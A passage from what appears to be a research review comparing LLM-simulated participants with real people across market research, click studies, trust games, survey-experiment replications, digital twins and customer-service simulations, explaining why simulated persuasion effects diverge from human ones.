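Market researchers have compared simulated and human answers more directly, but usually for stated intentions. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compares how likely simulated and real consumers say they are to buy a product. The method converts a model's written answer into a rating based on its meaning, instead of asking the model for a number. The simulated ratings varied with age and income much as people's did. The study concludes that models can be valid synthetic consumers for testing product ideas if researchers ask for their answers in a suitable way.

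Brand, Ngwe and Israeli, in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, estimated willingness to pay, the highest price at which someone would buy a product or feature. They asked models each survey question dozens of times and used the spread of answers. A researcher can infer a price from how often respondents choose a better but more expensive product over a cheaper one. The estimates were realistic and comparable to those from human studies.

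These results favour simulation and have practical value. But respondents in this kind of survey do not have to buy the product they choose. If they overstate what they would pay, a simulation that reproduces their answers perfectly will contain the same error. Comparing the simulated prices with sales would test whether they also hold for actual purchases.

A model may also predict what people pay for a product without accurately predicting how persuasion changes that amount. It may predict roughly what people pay for a laptop because its training data contain many prices and reviews, but the data may contain much less information about how much more people would pay after a sales pitch.

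### Where people and models click

Clicks allow a closer comparison because people and models can do nearly the same task. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 studies in which organisations had shown people an image of a website, app or diagram and asked where they would click first to complete a task. The studies had 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. GPT-4.1 received the same images and instructions, a description of the participants, and a list of places to click. In the main test, it estimated how many people in the whole group would click each place.

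GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of tasks. That might be enough for a designer who only wants to know which button most people will try first. But its distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks. People clicked an average of 9.0 different places per task, compared with 5.4 in the simulation. GPT-4.1 usually put most of its clicks in one place, even when people had divided theirs among several.

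Some of the matches came from easy tasks. When the instructions contained the words on the correct button, both people and GPT-4.1 tended to choose it. On less obvious tasks, GPT-4.1 often failed to predict the mistakes people made when they misunderstood a label, which are the mistakes a designer most needs to find.

The researchers also compared multiple-choice answers to follow-up questions, such as how confident participants felt. They measured the distance between human and simulated distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.28 for these answers and 0.48 for clicks, so the simulation matched what people said more closely than where they clicked. Yet the most popular human and simulated answers were the same for only 50% of the questions, a lower rate than for clicks. Many answers were ratings, so a small shift between neighbouring ratings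 could change the most popular one without changing the distribution much.

More detailed personas, more random sampling and the newer GPT-5.2, with or without step-by-step reasoning, brought no meaningful improvement. Kuric and colleagues conclude that models can't be relied on for more complex behaviour either, which is plausible, but they did not test it. All three researchers work for UXtweak, which provides a platform for research with human participants, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They analysed only one simulation per condition, after early tests showed little difference between repeated runs.

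Nobody in these studies tried to persuade the participants, so the results show how people act, but not how much a message changes their actions. A simulation can predict the most popular choice correctly and still miss a change completely. Suppose 55% of people click "Subscribe" on one version of a page and 65% on a more persuasive version, but the simulation predicts 90% for both. It identifies the most popular choice both times but predicts no effect, when the real effect is 10 percentage points.

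### Whether a model's choices follow its own predictions

When no human data exist, researchers can at least check whether a model's simulated choices agree with what the model predicts. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* with the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to the second player, with larger amounts showing more trust. The amount sent triples, and the second player chooses how much to return.

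The researchers asked a model how characteristics such as age, education and openness to experience would affect the amount people send. The same model then played the first player as 50 personas. For each characteristic, the researchers compared the predicted order of the groups with their order in the simulated games. When they asked about dollar amounts, the median rank correlation was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

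These correlations are coarse because some characteristics have very few groups. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. The errors in size are clearer. All three models overestimated the share of variation in payments that openness would explain in their own simulated games by more than 50 percentage points.

Reminding a model of its predictions before the game had mixed effects. In a version of the test where the models had ranked the groups by trust, the rank correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 2 27B, it fell from 0.40 to almost zero. When the researchers supplied altered predictions instead, the simulated choices usually followed them poorly. Researchers therefore can't assume that a simulated person will act on a belief written into the prompt.

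In a second test, each model predicted its own payments over six rounds against a partner who always returned a fixed amount. The errors generally grew as the model predicted further ahead, which matters for simulations of repeated decisions. However, Mannekote and colleagues tested only three models, all from 2024, and suggest that models trained to reason might be more consistent.

The games had no human players, so the results don't directly measure how closely the simulated payments resemble real ones. A model could predict its own choices perfectly even if those choices were unrealistic, so consistency would not prove realism. People's attitudes and actions often diverge, but a simulation that shows such divergence is realistic only if it does so in the same situations. For example, supporters might sign a petition more often without changing their ratings of it.

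### Which links have been tested

Using a simulated act to predict lasting behaviour requires several steps, and researchers have tested some of them much better than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From a model's stated intentions to people's stated intentions | Good agreement on purchase ratings and prices; large overstatement of environmental intentions in the study by Doudkin and colleagues |
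| From a model's costless acts to people's costless acts | A direct comparison for clicks; only a loose one for MakeMePay |
| From simulated acts to real acts by people | A comparison by Moore and colleagues between a bot with fixed rules and people who earned a small payment for choosing well, but no matched test of donations or petitions |
| From people's changed attitudes to their real acts | Two large petition experiments, with little or no correlation across conditions |
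| From people's real acts to their lasting behaviour | One follow-up of the donation experiment |

A simulation that matches human results at one step may not match them at the next. For example, it could match people's purchase ratings but not their purchases, or a single gift but not whether they give again.

About four and a half months after their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave returning participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). Effects on attitudes lasted slightly better. In the experiments on policy opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but was still detectable.

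The second donation was a new decision, so its result doesn't mean that the first gift had no lasting consequence. The charity kept the money, just as a signature stays on a petition after the signer loses interest. A person who pays a con artist once has lost that money, even if they would refuse a second request. The first real act matters most for harms of this kind, and it is where simulated persuadees most need a matched comparison with people.

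## Large-scale re-runs of social science experiments

Few researchers have tested the same persuasive conversation on both people and models, but several teams have rerun many other social science experiments with synthetic participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. They used GPT-4 to predict 469 treatment effects from 70 preregistered US survey experiments with nationally representative samples, totalling 119,330 people.

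For each simulated answer, the researchers gave GPT-4 the profile of an invented American, the experimental material and the survey question. According to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the study, the profile gave the person's age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The researchers then calculated treatment effects from the simulated answers in the same way as they would have from human answers.

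The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in an earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology wrote in a commentary that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones worked better than using either alone.

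GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of effects, which it overestimated by a factor of about two. The human forecasters also overestimated them, taz reports. This error matters for pilot testing, one of the uses Ashokkumar and colleagues examined. Suppose a researcher chooses a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect. If the real effect is half that size, the chance of detecting it falls to about 29%.

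Bickley writes that accuracy was broadly good across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. The researchers also tested the risk of misuse by having GPT-4 try to identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

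### Testing for memorised results

A model could appear to predict an experiment's results when those results were in its training data. To check for this, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analysed studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation remained high. It was also high for predictions from well-known open-weight models.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 was not just recalling the answers. It may still have relied on similar older studies, as a human expert would. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but if GPT-4 did this, its accuracy may not extend to interventions with few precedents, such as a long conversation with a chatbot that adapts its arguments to the user. The test also has to be repeated for each new model, because the results of all 70 experiments may be in the training data of a model trained in late 2026.

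A model that can describe a famous finding may still not reproduce it when it plays a participant. In the next comparison, models often behaved differently from the original participants, even though psychologists have written about some of the experiments for decades.

### Twelve human studies and 45 hypotheses

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, rebuilt 12 published studies of judgement, economic games and social psychology. They tested 45 hypotheses that later research with people had supported. They used ten models, each in four versions that ranged from no instructions about whom to play to a detailed life story. They simulated 6,588 participants with each version of each model.

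The researchers used two scores. The Probability Alignment Score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers estimate from each set of data the probability that the effect is positive, negative or absent. They multiply the human and simulated probabilities for each possibility and add up the results:

score = (positive, people × positive, models) + (negative, people × negative, models) + (absent, people × absent, models)

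Suppose the human data give probabilities of 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. If the simulated data give 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, the score is about 0.86. If the simulated effect is just as clear but in the opposite direction, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, the score is about 0.03. A simulation that gave all three possibilities equal probability would score 0.33 whatever the human result.

The Effect Consistency Score measures agreement on size:

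score = 1 − (mean squared difference between simulated and human effects) / (the mean squared difference expected if they were uncorrelated)

The concordance correlation coefficient is 1 when every simulated effect equals the human one and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when a simulation exaggerates the effects. If three human effects are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of a standard deviation and a simulation doubles each of them, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the concordance coefficient is only 0.36.

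The average score for conclusions ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across the 40 combinations of model and version. Many individual tests clearly succeeded or failed, with 25% scoring above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where people had shown an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction.

Effect size was even harder to predict. GPT-5 Nano had the best score, 0.29, which is lower than the score for uniform doubling in the example above. Dividing every prediction by the same number would correct uniform doubling but not GPT-5 Nano's errors, because it overstated some effects and understated others. Across all the models, among effects that had the right direction and were large enough to compare, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. Overestimates were more common than underestimates.

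One failure involved framing. People tend to prefer a certain outcome when a choice is described in terms of gains and a gamble when it is described in terms of losses, but the models often chose the certain outcome in both cases. In another study, students thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were, by an average of 1.71 points. The median simulated gap was 0.63 points.

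Some of the errors in effect size may come from the human figures. In the original study of one pair of economic games, people offered more money when the recipient could reject the offer, an effect of about 1.6 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues list two later sources that put the difference at about 0.4. The benchmark compares simulations with the original study, so a simulation that matched the later figures would count as a large underestimate.

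Telling a model to act as a human participant did not reliably help. The score for conclusions noticeably rose for 15 of the 45 hypotheses and fell for another 15. Adding demographic details improved the average by 0.034. Then adding life stories barely changed the average, but it helped with 15 hypotheses and hurt with 11. For Gemini 3 Flash, the life stories raised the score on judgement tasks from 0.62 to 0.67 but cut it on economic games from 0.45 to 0.20. A prompt that works on one kind of experiment could therefore make the simulation worse on another.

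These results look much worse than GPT-4's predictions of the US survey experiments, but the two are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ and several of the ten models are small, cheap versions. The estimates of how much each prompt helps are also uncertain, since they come from only 12 studies.

### Digital twins

A digital twin relies on extensive information from one real person, rather than on a life story invented by a researcher, which may be wrong about the people it is meant to represent. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, which took an average of 145 minutes to complete and covered personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, among other topics. They put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into the model's prompt.

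They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asked each person's digital twin the same questions. The 1,784 participants provided data on 164 outcomes, including whether they would share a particular article on social media. Because the studies were new, the models were unlikely to have seen the results. Earlier tests of digital twins had used well-known surveys and experiments.

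The table compares the twins with models that had less information. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and the simulated one, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how closely the simulated answers match the pattern of which people gave higher or lower answers to the same question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
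| None, with answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy was 75%, compared with 73% for a model that knew nothing about the person and 63% for random answers. The extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic details. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.197 it still accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

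Earlier work had looked more promising partly because it used a different measure. Park and co-workers, who based their simulations on interviews, calculated the correlation between simulated and real answers across questions for each person. Nearly everyone agrees with certain statements and rejects certain others, so even a generic simulated person would do fairly well on that measure. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so knowing the typical answer doesn't help.

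The averages were not very accurate either. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Averaging the answers of about ten people would give a similarly accurate estimate.

Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release on the study, summarises the five distortions the researchers found. The twins reflected too little of what made each person distinctive, and they relied on stereotypes, so a woman's twin might answer as an average woman would. They were more accurate for people with high education and income. They were also more rational than people and more optimistic about human behaviour and technology.

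The twins' answers also varied less than people's. This can make an effect measured in standard deviations look larger even when the simulated difference in points is correct. If a message raises agreement by 2 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.1 standard deviations. If simulated answers also rise by 2 points but have a standard deviation of 10, the effect is 0.2.

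This may account for some of the inflation in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), which replicated psychology and management experiments with several models. Its simulated effects were two to three times as large as the human ones, measured in a way that depends on spread. This can't account for all the inflation in other studies, because the synthetic participants in Doudkin and colleagues' environmental experiment also moved many more points than the human participants did.

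### Predicting what people believe and what changes it

A simulation can describe people's beliefs well without predicting what would change them. Suppose researchers randomly show a message about climate change to half of a sample. The table shows average belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, for people on the political left and right, alongside the results of two imaginary simulations.

| | Left, no message | Left, message | Right, no message | Right, message | Average error in the four means | Treatment effect |
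|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 82 | 40 | 42 | | 2 |
| Simulation A | 78 | 84 | 38 | 44 | 2 | 6 |
| Simulation B | 90 | 92 | 50 | 52 | 10 | 2 |

Simulation A has good descriptive fit, meaning that its predicted beliefs are close to the real ones. But it triples the effect of the message. Simulation B is 10 points too high everywhere and gets the effect exactly right, so it has better causal fit. The reason is that

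error in the treatment effect = error with the message − error without it

When one condition is subtracted from the other, an error shared by both cancels out, but small errors in opposite directions add up. Most of the variation in the table comes from the 40-point gap between left and right. A model can therefore look accurate by reproducing that gap, even if it captures almost nothing of the message's effect.

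Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, found this problem in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned each person to a control group or one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus on climate change or writing a letter to a future generation. Li and Ji gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each person's background and the intervention, and asked for that person's climate beliefs, support for policies and environmental action, which was measured by a task people could do to have up to eight trees planted.

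The models described a country's average beliefs very well, with an error between 0.24 and 0.65 points out of 100. The error for average policy support ranged from almost nothing to 8.6 points, and for average action it was about 8 to 14 points. But when the models predicted treatment effects, their average error was about 9 points across the three outcomes.

Noise in the human data inflates that last figure. Dividing the sample by country and condition leaves about 80 people in each group. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would put a measured effect about 3 points from the true one on average. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 4.3 points, though it had the advantage of being fitted to some of the human answers in each condition. The language models' errors are too large to come from noise alone.

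Good descriptive fit in a country was also of little use for predicting small causal errors there. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.22 for belief, 0.12 for policy support and −0.08 for action. Two of the ten countries with the smallest descriptive errors were also among the ten with the smallest causal errors, compared with an average of 1.6 expected by chance.

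Improving one kind of fit could worsen the other. In one version, Li and Ji showed the models the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. This raised the correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ranking of the countries and the real order from about 0.39 to 0.65. But Claude's average error in predicting effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points, and Gemini's rose from 16.4 to 36.7.

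In another version, the model first inferred the person's environmental values, beliefs and sense of obligation. GPT-4o-mini's average error in effects on belief fell from 12.5 to 3.9 points, and on policy support from 6.5 to 3.5. Its error on action hardly changed, from 8.4 to 8.7.

The reasoning prompt made the simulated people's actions match their beliefs far too closely. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real people, but in GPT-4o-mini's simulation it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. The interventions' effects on belief and on action were also almost uncorrelated among real people (−0.03), but had a correlation of 0.82 in the simulation with the reasoning prompt. In the UK petition experiments, too, effects on attitudes did little to predict effects on signing, which a simulation that ties action closely to belief would miss.

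The errors varied with the type of intervention. GPT-4o-mini overestimated the effect on belief by about 10 points when people had to imagine a situation, such as their own future, by about 8 points when the intervention was based on reasons and evidence, and by only 3.3 points when it appealed to group norms.

Li and Ji found a similar separation between descriptive and causal errors in two other climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries. But all three experiments are about climate, and the researchers used small models that are several generations old. Newer models may make smaller errors, but good descriptive fit would be weak evidence that their causal errors are smaller.

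### A strong correlation and a failed experiment

Simulated treatment effects can correlate strongly with real ones across many experiments and still be badly wrong within each experiment. Imagine two experiments that each test three messages:

| | Message A | Message B | Message C | Message D | Message E | Message F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
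| Simulated effect | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The correlation across all six messages is 0.95 because the simulation correctly predicts that the second experiment's messages work better than the first's. Within each experiment the correlation is −1, so a campaign that used the simulation to choose a message would pick the worst one in both experiments.

Some of GPT-4's success could have come from differences of this kind, because the 70 experiments covered many subjects and had fewer than seven effects each on average. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large studies that compare many interventions at once. These had 606 effects, about 40 per study. The correlations were lower but still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies also differed in including field experiments, so the closer comparisons may not explain the drop.

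Even a correlation of 0.85 within a single experiment would leave each effect quite uncertain. If the real effects had a standard deviation of 4 points, the typical error would be 2.1 points even after the best possible rescaling of the predictions. A message with a predicted effect of 2 points could then easily have a real effect of 0 or 4 points.

Direction is easier to predict than size when most interventions work as intended, but a simulated effect is informative only if the simulation can also show no effect. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, the models produced statistically significant effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the original study had found none, though some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in the replication's 154 experiments, according to *The AI interviewer*, a later paper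 that summarises the work. That is about the same as the rate at which the models produced significant effects where the original studies had found none.

GPT-4 reproduced only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, a message might work on young people but not on older ones. Predicting this interaction requires four accurate averages, one for each age group with and without the message, whereas predicting a single treatment effect requires two. If each simulated average has an independent error of 2 points, the typical error is 2.8 points for one group's treatment effect and 4 points for the difference between the two groups' effects. Averaging over everyone can hide such errors, but a developer who wants to know whether a model influences teenagers unusually strongly needs the prediction for that group.

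## Why simulated and human outcomes diverge

In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone reads a message. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) explains that nobody can go through both the treatment and the control condition without the first affecting the second, but a researcher can copy a synthetic participant and put each copy in a different condition. Comparing copies could be even fairer than comparing randomly assigned groups, but it is fair only if the copies are still the same person after reading different messages.

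### User drift

Simulated users who are meant to be the same person often differ between the conditions being compared. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this problem "user drift". A prompt usually gives only a few details about a person, such as "a 30-year-old man", and the model infers the rest from the other text it has processed, including the message. Suppose two AI health coaches talk to copies of this man. If one coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may start to write as a serious athlete. If the other speaks more generally, it may write as someone who rarely exercises. If the second man reports more satisfaction, the second coach may be better, or the model may be simulating someone who is easier to please.

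The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trace the problem to training data. In everyday life, the messages people receive depend on who they are, and athletes are more likely to choose technical coaches. A model that has learned this association treats the message as a clue about the reader. Random assignment breaks the association in a real experiment, but nothing in an ordinary prompt tells the model that the message was random. The simulated effect therefore has two parts:

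simulated effect = effect on a fixed group + effect of changing who is in the group

In an imaginary example, synthetic participants read a message in favour of either stricter border enforcement or immigration reform, then say whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high priority. Among conservatives, 85% say yes after the enforcement message and 80% after the reform message. Among liberals, the figures are 35% and 30%. The messages therefore differ in effect by 5 points in both groups, but the prompts don't specify the participants' politics.

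| What the model does | Conservatives after enforcement message | Conservatives after reform message | "High priority" after enforcement message | "High priority" after reform message | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the same group both times | 50% | 50% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Assumes readers agree with the message | 70% | 30% | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Assumes readers need persuading | 40% | 60% | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

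Drift can thus multiply an effect by five or reverse it, even when the model knows exactly how each kind of person would respond.

### Testing for drift with negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment can't affect. For example, a message about immigration doesn't change a reader's race, so if the researcher asks synthetic participants their race afterwards, the answers should have the same distribution in both conditions. If the distributions differ, the model is simulating different groups of people in the two conditions.

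Lin and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. If 60% of simulated readers are white, 20% Black and 20% Asian after one message and 50%, 30% and 20% are after the other, the distance is 0.10. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

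The researchers tested six models in an immigration survey and in conversations where an assistant recommended a book or film. One version of the assistant praised the book or film, and the other was negative about it. The prompts gave only age and sex. Before any correction, most models drifted substantially, though two of the smaller and older ones drifted very little in the conversations about films. The researchers suggest that models better at inferring missing details may drift more. The survey results suggest the opposite, because Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, drifted the most there.

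Chance alone produces some distance between conditions. The researchers ran most models 30 times per persona in each condition. With 30 runs, the expected distance without any drift is about 0.10 for a yes-or-no trait that is equally likely either way. They ran Gemini 3 Flash only five times per persona, which raises it to about 0.25. A distance therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the distance between repeated runs of the same condition.

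The choice of trait matters too. Some of the controls in the survey were opinions on other issues, such as gun violence, which a political message might change in real people. Race is less prone to this problem, but checking it may miss a shift in politics. In the conversations about books, the race and party of some simulated readers hardly changed between conditions, yet the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added details to the personas. Stability in one negative control is therefore weak evidence that there is no drift.

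The experiments show that drift happens and that the estimated effects change when researchers try to remove it. They had no human participants, so they don't show how much of the gap between simulated and human results drift explains.

### When fuller personas help or harm

The obvious remedy is to describe each person more fully, so that the model has less to fill in. Lin and colleagues asked the synthetic participants for missing details after each message. They pooled the answers from both conditions, so that neither message alone would determine what the person is like, and added one answer, drawn at random, to the persona in both. They then repeated the process, adding two details at a time.

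Details related to the topic usually reduced drift. In the survey, these included whether the person worked in an industry that employs many immigrants. But general details (region, income, education and marital status) at first increased drift in several models, possibly because such details make a person harder to classify. A model might classify a 25-year-old woman as liberal whichever message she reads. If the prompt adds that she is married and lives in the South, that classification may be less certain, so the message can have more influence on the model's answer.

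*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found the same mixed effect when comparing simulated purchase decisions with people's. The researchers asked about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at randomly chosen prices, and asked GPT-4o-mini the same. People bought less as prices rose, but simulated purchases first rose and then fell. When the researchers asked the model to fill in the background, a higher price led it to generate higher prices for competing products and for the customer's last purchase of the product.

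Adding demographic details brought the simulated purchases closer to people's, but adding the price of a competing product caused a new error. In the researchers' Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the error first fell and then rose as the researchers increased the number of personal details from 14 to 30. A detail in a prompt can make the model respond to something that a person would ignore, so a fuller persona may reduce drift but still make the behaviour less realistic.

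Gui and Toubia also told the models that the price had been chosen at random, which reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Drift would explain this improvement, but the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' choices. The models in the ChangeMyView study gave very different answers as posters and as observers, so part of the gain could come from that change. Training the model on people's answers about other types of product helped much more, reducing the error to 0.13, or 0.11 when it was also told that prices were random.

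### Too much knowledge and too little doubt

Developers train language models on far more text than most survey participants have read, and train them to answer questions. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared its human panel with synthetic respondents on the same surveys. When an opinion question offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and synthetic respondents 4%, even though Pew had told the synthetic respondents that it was realistic not to know some things.

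They also knew too much. Across 13 factual questions, people were right about half the time and synthetic respondents about 80% of the time. Four of the questions show the range:

| Correct answer | People | Synthetic respondents |
|---|---|---|
| The First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press | 52% | 98% |
| NATO's members are mainly in Europe and North America | 58% | 98% |
| European NATO members have increased their defence spending | 34% | 56% |
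| The US Constitution does not protect the press from private companies | 33% | 30% |

When synthetic respondents didn't give the right answer, they almost always said they were not sure, whereas people often chose a wrong answer. A simulated public of this kind therefore has hardly any false beliefs for a persuader to correct or exploit.

The comparison shows that synthetic respondents know more than people do, at least in Pew's set-up. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites similar findings elsewhere, including simulated school pupils who can't set aside what the model knows. The effect on persuasion is an inference. If a message taught every reader that the First Amendment protects the press, the share of correct answers would rise by 48 points among people but only 2 points among Pew's synthetic respondents. A simulation would then understate the effect of new information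 and any change in opinion that followed from it.

Excess certainty could produce errors in either direction. Unsure people may be easy to persuade, so leaving them out of a simulation would understate the effect. But people who understand little of a technical argument may ignore it, while a model can follow every step, so the simulation could also overstate the effect. To isolate this cause, researchers could teach human participants the relevant facts beforehand and check whether their responses move closer to the simulated ones.

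### Narrow and extreme behaviour

Even a simulation with a realistic average may contain too few kinds of people, as with the digital twins' compressed answers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice moves it ahead faster and earns more immediately, but raises the chance that the winner loses everything. The study used data from 340 people and 60 runs of each of seven models.

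People made the unsafe choice 56% of the time in the first five rounds. The models' averages ran from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Individual people's rates covered almost the whole range, while each model's rates stayed within a fairly narrow band. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into 11 common patterns. All 11 appeared among the people, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns.

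GPT-5.4-nano's average, 54%, was almost the same as people's. But people's choices depended mostly on the opponent's previous move, while no single factor predicted the model's choices well. A researcher who compared only the averages would have judged this model the most humanlike and would probably have been wrong about how it reacts to an aggressive opponent.

Some of the narrowness comes from the design. The models had no personas in this comparison, so 60 runs of one model are more like one person playing 60 games than 60 people playing one each. Personas did change behaviour in a version with three to five companies. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose unsafe development 6% of the time with the most cautious personas and 63% with the most risk-tolerant ones. A mixture of personas might reproduce the human range, but researchers would have to know the right mixture. Pham and colleagues,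 who call their findings exploratory, also found that a small model they tested in detail could recall the game's rules almost perfectly but usually failed to work out how a move changed the state of the race. Unusual play can therefore reflect confusion as well as a different strategy.

The game did not involve persuasion, but a simple calculation suggests how narrowness would affect a persuasion experiment. Suppose people's resistance to a request is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a message persuades everyone below 40, or 40% of them. The same message will persuade all the synthetic participants if they each have a resistance of 30, and none if they each have a resistance of 50. A small difference in a uniform group's resistance can therefore determine whether the simulation greatly overstates the effect or misses it entirely.

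### Dependence on the simulating model

Results also depend on which model plays the person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests, such as returning an order to an online shop. The agent was always GPT-4o, and only the model playing the customer changed. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5, and two other models gave rates in between. Each rate is an average of three runs, and the gap of nearly 9 points is about three times its standard error.

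The agent therefore seemed to improve although it had not changed. A persuader's score could rise or fall in the same way. The experiments by Bozdag and colleagues suggest that it does, because GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B differed greatly in their resistance to persuasion. The error could go in either direction, depending on which model the researcher chooses.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people complete 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of simulated success, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The agent's success rate with US participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but the errors varied with difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success.

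The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones. Chance probably explains part of this, because they sorted the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 20% in simulation will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Some tasks were therefore probably classed as "hardest" by chance, and would also have succeeded more often in a new set of simulated runs.

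### Training towards agreeableness

Developers train chat models to be helpful and to keep working towards a user's goal. If a model still behaves this way to some degree when it plays the user, synthetic participants will be too cooperative, and the simulation will overstate persuasion.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same τ-bench tasks. The models volunteered more information at the start, pushed back less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably than the people did. In the conversations that Seshadri and colleagues collected, 39% of simulated customers' messages contained polite expressions such as "please", compared with 20% of people's.

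Agreeableness inflates a treatment effect only if it is stronger when someone is trying to persuade than in the control group. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) provides evidence that it is stronger, from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for a partner for an adult child, and 793 of them paid. At several points in a sample of the conversations, a model used everything said so far to write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

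After a neutral question, 3.5% of real parents and 4.7% of simulated ones seemed to be considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45% and 75%. The agent chose when to pitch, so these increases aren't treatment effects, but the simulated parents were much more receptive to a pitch than the real ones. Among parents who never paid, 25% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real parents wrote "busy" or "no need" in places where simulated parents asked about the price.

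On a five-stage scale from resisting to deciding, the simulated messages were on average 0.40 of a stage too close to buying for parents who never paid and 0.09 too close for parents who did. Telling the model that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10, but put the messages for buyers 0.19 of a stage too far from buying. Chen argues that this only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, and that prompting therefore can't solve the problem.

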